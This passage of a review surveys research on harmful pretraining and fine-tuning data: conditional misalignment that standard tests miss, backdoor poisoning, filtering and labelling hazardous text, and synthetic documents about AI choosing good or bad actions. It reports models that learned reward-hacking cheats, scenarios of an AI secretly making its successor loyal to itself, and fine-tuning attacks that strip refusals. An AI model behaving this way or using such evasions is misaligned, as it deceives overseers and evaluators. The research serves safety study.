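These three questions were selected, and the rates are low. But none of the questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to put poison in fish dishes. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to particular questions. It gave some misaligned answers even to ordinary questions when only 10% of its training recipes were harmful.

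Harmful recipes made up a fifth of the data and included every fish recipe. The safe recipes diluted the harmful ones in the dataset as a whole, but they gave the model no examples of safe fish dishes.

A second experiment combined insecure code with chats in which an assistant gives helpful and harmless answers. The researchers asked the eight standard questions, first unchanged and then with an instruction to fill in a template that presented the answer as Python text. The questions themselves had nothing to do with programming.

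| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The limits for the standard test apply to every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, so a small amount of benign chat seems to be enough to make the model look safe on that test. In the original study, where all the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on code-like ones. Dilution worked much less well on code-like prompts, where cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth.

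Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that training on harmful examples both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it to behave differently in certain contexts. The training loss helps explain why benign chat mainly affects the general tendencies. A general tendency towards bad behaviour makes the benign chat harder to predict, which raises the loss. A tendency limited to code-like contexts lowers the loss on insecure code without raising it on chat, so training creates little pressure to remove it.

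The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, with both insecure code and bad security advice. With the security advice, asking for a beginner-level explanation was enough to produce misaligned answers.

### Why less harmful data can sometimes do more harm

On average over the eight questions, misalignment in the code-like format rose steadily with the share of insecure code. For some questions, however, the rate of misaligned answers jumped once the share passed a certain level. For others, including an offer to grant the model a single wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as the share increased further.

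For a question with such a peak, reducing the share of harmful data from a high level to an intermediate one would make the model's answers worse. To check whether the peak was random variation between runs, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

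They don't identify the cause, but benign chat could have two opposite effects. It gives the model more practice at answering harmlessly, but the clearer contrast between chat and code could also teach the model to treat code-like prompts as a separate case. If the contrast matters more for a certain question, adding some chat could increase misalignment there before further chat reduces it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

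### Adding benign data afterwards

A developer who finds harmful data after training can't change the original mix, but can train the model further on benign examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of benign chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but in the code-like format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate in the standard test.

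Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is only about ten answers, compared with about one in the standard test. Later benign training therefore removed nearly all the misalignment these questions could detect, even in the format that brought out the most. Most of the remaining misaligned behaviour in this format came from two of the eight questions. The researchers also found leftover conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when they used a different collection of benign chat.

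Later training can be less effective when it covers only some of the situations a model works in. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the models' misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they carried out tasks as agents.

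A standard test can miss such behaviour because the right context is rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand resembles the harmful data, and the model misbehaves on 22.3% of those prompts and never otherwise. A tester who draws prompts at random would need about 13,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer. Someone who knew the context could see one within about a dozen prompts, but a tester who doesn't know what harmful data went into training is unlikely to guess it.

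### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Dubiński and colleagues ran only small-scale fine-tuning experiments, but they argue that the results are also relevant to pretraining. They reason that any harmful examples in a pretraining corpus are mixed with a lot of benign text, so features of the harmful examples could become cues for misaligned behaviour. They didn't test this inference by pretraining a model.

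This result may not hold for models pretrained on a web corpus. Harmful data made up at least 5% of the mixtures tested, which is likely far more than in a web corpus, and a model may never learn a pattern that is too rare. The harmful examples were also unusually consistent, since every fish recipe was dangerous. A web corpus contains many safe fish recipes, as well as secure code and warnings about insecure code, so a model would see good examples in most contexts too. A pretrained model also goes through extensive post-training before release.

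The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues make the inference more plausible, because they show that a minute share of pretraining data can teach a model a behaviour tied to a context. But the poisoned documents were designed to teach one behaviour. No one has tested whether harmful text that enters a corpus by accident has a similar effect.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that mixing in benign data often eliminates misalignment on ordinary prompts and lowers the rate when a cue is present, so it may still be worth doing if developers know its limits. The size of the benefit depends on how the model is used. With the GPT-4o rates for 20% insecure code, if one prompt in a hundred had the code-like format, at most about 0.6% of all answers would be misaligned, compared with about 20% using the rates from the original study, which had no benign data. If half of all prompts had the code-like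 format, as might happen in a programming tool, about 11% of answers would be misaligned even with the benign data.

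## Removing, labelling or outweighing harmful data

Adding unrelated benign text is an unreliable remedy because it leaves the harmful text in place and gives the model no better examples of the same situations. A developer who can identify harmful text, or at least predict the behaviour it might teach, has more precise options. They can remove the text before training, or keep it and label it as harmful so that the model learns to recognise it. They can also add examples of good behaviour in the same kinds of situation, in the hope of outweighing the bad ones.

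All three approaches have experimental support, but researchers have mostly tested them on different harms. These include dangerous knowledge, such as which changes make a virus spread more easily; toxic style, meaning insults, threats and slurs; and bad dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users or resist shutdown. A method that works for one of these harms can fail for another.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

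Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. Anyone who can download the model can retrain it until it answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred fine-tuning steps are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. It tests whether a model not trained on that knowledge in the first place would withstand more fine-tuning.

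Their filter has two stages. The first flags any training document that contains at least two technical terms from a list, which a large language model extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The second uses a classifier to decide whether to drop each flagged document. About 92% of documents are never flagged, so running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining collection. In the mid-training data, the stricter version dropped 9.4% of documents and the two-stage version 5.0%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

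The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons but harmless in itself, served as a safe measure of dangerous knowledge. Models trained on filtered text did poorly on it, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the post-training safeguards tested for comparison. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

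Fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but a model trained on filtered data has to learn the missing facts from scratch. The biography experiments showed how many times a fact may have to appear in training before a model learns it.

The test had two limits. The unfiltered model answered only about 50% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing, because the researchers stopped training at that level to save compute. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out of the model. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning were about 0.05% of the original training, and an attacker with more text and computing power could fine-tune for longer.

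Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

A finer filter could discard less harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so they can remove a dangerous paragraph and keep the rest of the page. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), Lee, Han and Yun scored sentences from the collection of risky biology text that supplied the word list for *Deep Ignorance*, and only 40.5% were above their threshold for hazardous content. The figure is rough because their score depends on similarity to certain keywords,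 but it suggests that even highly suspicious documents contain a lot of harmless text.

The text that remains after filtering may still let a model work out what was removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 135-million-parameter models on artificial text about drugs and their effects. It classed a statement such as "drug B causes heart failure" as benign, because a patient may need to know it, but classed naming a drug in response to a request for something that causes heart failure as harmful.

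The researchers removed all the harmful statements and taught the model to refuse harmful requests. It refused direct requests but gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the start of its reply. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 43.2%. The model had learned the connection from the benign statements and could use it in reverse. Removing every mention of an unsafe effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

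This helps to explain why the broad filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked. It removed whole documents on the subject, including many harmless ones, so the model had less material from which to reconstruct the harmful information. The filter probably also weakened the model on neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology, which tests of unrelated abilities would not reveal.

### Filtering out toxic language

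Toxic language is harder to separate from useful text because it occurs in writing on every subject. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and the Pile. They scored documents for toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and for quality with a classifier that detects text similar to books, Wikipedia and selected websites. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

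| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, loose cut-off | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, medium cut-off | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, strict cut-off | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, loose cut-off | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict cut-off | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Stricter toxicity filters made models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for a model that has to moderate comments. They also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of training text may be the cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the average score, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it.

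Quality filters, by contrast, improved question answering and the recognition of toxicity but made the models' own writing more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, since they are well edited but contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. Leaving books out of the Pile lowered the score for toxic output by 6.2%, but also lowered the question-answering score by 2.7%. A quality filter therefore can't replace a toxicity filter. Removing the highest-quality text also made the output more toxic, so toxicity doesn't steadily rise or fall with the quality of the training data.

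A developer could leave toxic text in the pretraining data and try to train the model later not to produce it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on selected text made models less likely to write toxic language unprompted, but some prompts could still lead them to write it.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs to see toxic text so that developers can suppress toxicity later. Their argument starts from how a model represents concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept can disturb others. For concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, they define entanglement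 as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change a concept without moving along any other concept's direction. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest overlap between two concepts' directions is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). For a tiny model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Giving that model more examples of a rare pattern lowered the pattern's entanglement towards the average of the others.

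One study trained Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from the message board 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points, and the runs used roughly 20 to 26 billion tokens. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations slightly more accurately when 25% of the training data came from 4chan than when all of it came from C4.

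The main method for suppressing toxicity was steering, which shifts activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The best results came from training data that was 10% toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen prompts: clean model | ToxiGen prompts: 10% toxic text | RealToxicityPrompts: clean model | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% toxic text |
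|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with toxic text did worse than the clean model without any treatment, but better with every treatment. However, strong steering raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the toxic-text model with strong steering of the clean one, because they gave almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the toxic-text model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on the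 other prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage was clearer with weak steering and with training on preferred answers, which barely raised the loss.

The researchers added 4chan text without removing any C4, so the toxic-text models also trained on slightly more tokens in total. With more than 10% toxic text, steering became less effective again. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own model by experiment. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering, because without it these models produce more toxic output than a model trained on clean text.

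The argument doesn't apply to dangerous facts. Recognising an insult is useful and requires little dangerous knowledge, but a model that clearly represents how to make a pathogen more infectious has the knowledge the developer wanted to withhold.

### Labelling harmful text

Conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues described in 2023, puts a label in front of each piece of text to show whether it is acceptable. The model trains on both kinds, and the developer supplies the "acceptable" label when people use the model. Given that label, an ideal model would reproduce the distribution of the acceptable text, as would an ideal model trained only on the text labelled acceptable. In theory, then, labelling and removal lead to the same default behaviour. However, a model trained with labels has also learned what harmful text looks like, and someone who supplies the other label can make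 it write some.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that training of this kind gave lower toxicity than later fine-tuning in models with about 100 million parameters. However, real models don't always follow the label. For comparison with steering, Li and colleagues used a sentence stating whether the text was toxic as the label. It more than halved toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, from 41.4 to 19.0, but barely reduced it on the other set, from 31.2 to 30.1.

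*Mark, Don't Erase* reverses the default by labelling harmful text and leaving everything else unlabelled. Lee and colleagues continued pretraining existing models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with a special token before each sentence containing hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse them when it was absent, as it always is for users.

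| Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | General knowledge and biology (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Trained only to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Best method for erasing knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Labelled hazardous text | 17.9% | 74.2% |

A model trained only to refuse also refused many harmless questions. When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, this model refused 48.2% of ordinary virology questions, and the labelled model refused 30.1%. The labelled model still refused 87.9% of hazardous questions. Lee and colleagues think a model can separate hazardous from harmless questions more precisely when it has learned the answers it is refusing to give. In 24 runs where they varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused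 more selectively, though the correlation was moderate (0.54).

The results were weaker on some other models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still scored 30.2% on WMDP-Bio, and its general score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. Much of the benefit also came from fine-tuning. On a 0-to-1 scale combining safety and usefulness, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.701 without any labels in continued pretraining and 0.831 with the best labelling.

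Typing the token into a question didn't elicit the answers, and refusals rose slightly. But the knowledge is still in the model, and the researchers explicitly exclude attackers who can change its parameters. They also did not test using labels from the start of pretraining.

### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

The developer can add an explanation of why the text is harmful, as well as a label. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) combines several such changes. A language model rewrites harmful passages so that they keep useful facts but explain the danger, and it turns the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Harmful text also gets warning tags at random points. When the trained model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam develops ten candidate continuations at once and drops the half most likely to lead to a warning tag.

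Sam and colleagues studied when these changes should begin. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model got the modified harmful text from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The same two starts also did best after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals, the 20% start was best. With SafeBeam, an early start usually worked best, probably because the model had more training in linking the tags to harmful content. However, the 20% and 60% starts better resisted an attack that searches for character strings that defeat refusals.

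Models that started earlier also saw more modified text, so timing and quantity changed together. Quantity alone can't explain why a middle start was sometimes best, but the experiment can't completely separate the two effects. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they have not tested this explanation.

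The poor result for safe text does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the tests measured different things. A model that lacks the facts needed to build a weapon can still continue a harmful passage, because its training data contained no examples of anyone declining to.

Li, Tang and colleagues put safety judgements into the training text. They divided documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a note after each one labelling it safe or unsafe. The text stopped after an unsafe segment, so the model learned to check what it had just written and stop if it was harmful. In the artificial world of drugs, adding these notes to the filtered text cut the rate of harmful answers from 30.6% to 7.6% when an attacker wrote the start of the reply, and from 43.2% to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

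They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text with such notes. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned the notes only in post-training, but raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and a public model from *Safety Pretraining* each complied with more than 75%.

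The low figure depended on the company running the model mixing about 30 safety examples into the attacker's fine-tuning data and prompting the model to begin each reply with a safety note. Without these measures, the compliance rate was 79.5% after the attack and 20.75% even after harmless fine-tuning. The notes can therefore help defend a model that stays on a company's servers, but they offer little protection once anyone can download it.

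### Outweighing bad examples of AI behaviour

Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes it behaving badly. A model trained on this text may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant and then behave that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Its baseline used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

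The researchers wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, with the AI behaving well in some and badly in others. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The new documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for the models trained on them.

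| Training text | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced the rate much more than removing text about AI did. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it, and the filtered data would have contained no such examples. The same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook questions are only a partial check of whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

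Few web pages describe an AI assistant making a high-stakes choice, so the new documents could dominate that context even at a weight of 1%, which may explain their large effect. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, by contrast, the benign chat gave the model good examples in the wrong context.

All the models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25. The post-training data mainly covered misuse and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power, so more relevant post-training might reduce the gap further.

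As with toxic text, the model with added bad examples was better after post-training than the ordinary one, though worse than the one with good examples. But when the bad examples came late in training, some of the harm persisted after post-training. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples, about a tenth of the original amount, in the last 1% of pretraining gave a final result only two points worse than adding them throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating the whole run.

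Tice and colleagues tested choices between two written options, which is very different from observing a model act over a long task. They did not repeat their pretraining runs, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning now common in large models. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

### Costs, missed documents and access to the parameters

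The reported losses in general ability are mostly small, but the studies used different models and tests, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Method | Reported effect on general ability |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | No loss seen in unrelated abilities |
| Removing text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | Average of 7 tests: 49% to 48% |
| Adding good examples of AI throughout (Tice and colleagues) | Average of 7 tests: 49% to 45% |
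| Adding good examples of AI late (Tice and colleagues) | Average of 7 tests: 49% to 47% |
| Adding rewritten harmful text from the start, compared with safe text only (Sam and colleagues) | Average of 7 tests: 36.1% to 37.2% |

Scores on some individual tests again changed more than these averages. Good examples throughout pretraining lowered accuracy by 11 points on both a school science test and a test of physical common sense. Examples added late left the science score almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, from 53% to 47%.

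Removal and labelling both depend on a detector, and every detector misses some harmful text. If 10% of a collection is toxic and the detector catches 90% of that, about 1.1% of the text left after filtering is still toxic. The same is true of the text labelled acceptable in conditional training. False alarms do less harm with labelling than with removal, because the model can still learn from a harmless page that has the wrong label. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, labelling too few sentences left more hazardous answers, while labelling too many lowered accuracy on ordinary virology.

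A filter for dangerous facts may not need to catch every relevant document. One that catches 95% of them makes each fact about 20 times as rare, which could push the fact below the frequency a model needs to learn it. But that threshold falls as models grow. If it falls at the rate Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies, a model about 13 times as large could learn the same facts from the documents that remain. A filter that prevents a model with 6.9 billion parameters from learning these facts may therefore fail with a much larger one.

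Missed documents are a more serious problem when they all teach the same simple behaviour. If a corpus contains 9,700 such documents, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 485, still more than the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor. A developer can add good examples without finding every bad document, and Tice and colleagues got similar results from good examples with and without filtering. But the developer has to predict which situations matter, and good examples of behaviour can't remove a dangerous fact.

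The choice also depends on who has access to the model's parameters. If anyone can download the model, removal is the best-supported defence against misuse of dangerous knowledge, because labels and safety notes leave that knowledge in the parameters. A company that keeps the parameters private can use labels and safety notes to preserve more of the related science. For toxic style and bad dispositions, the experiments favour keeping some harmful text with clear context or adding good examples, since models trained only on safe text were worse at recognising harm or more likely to continue harmful text.
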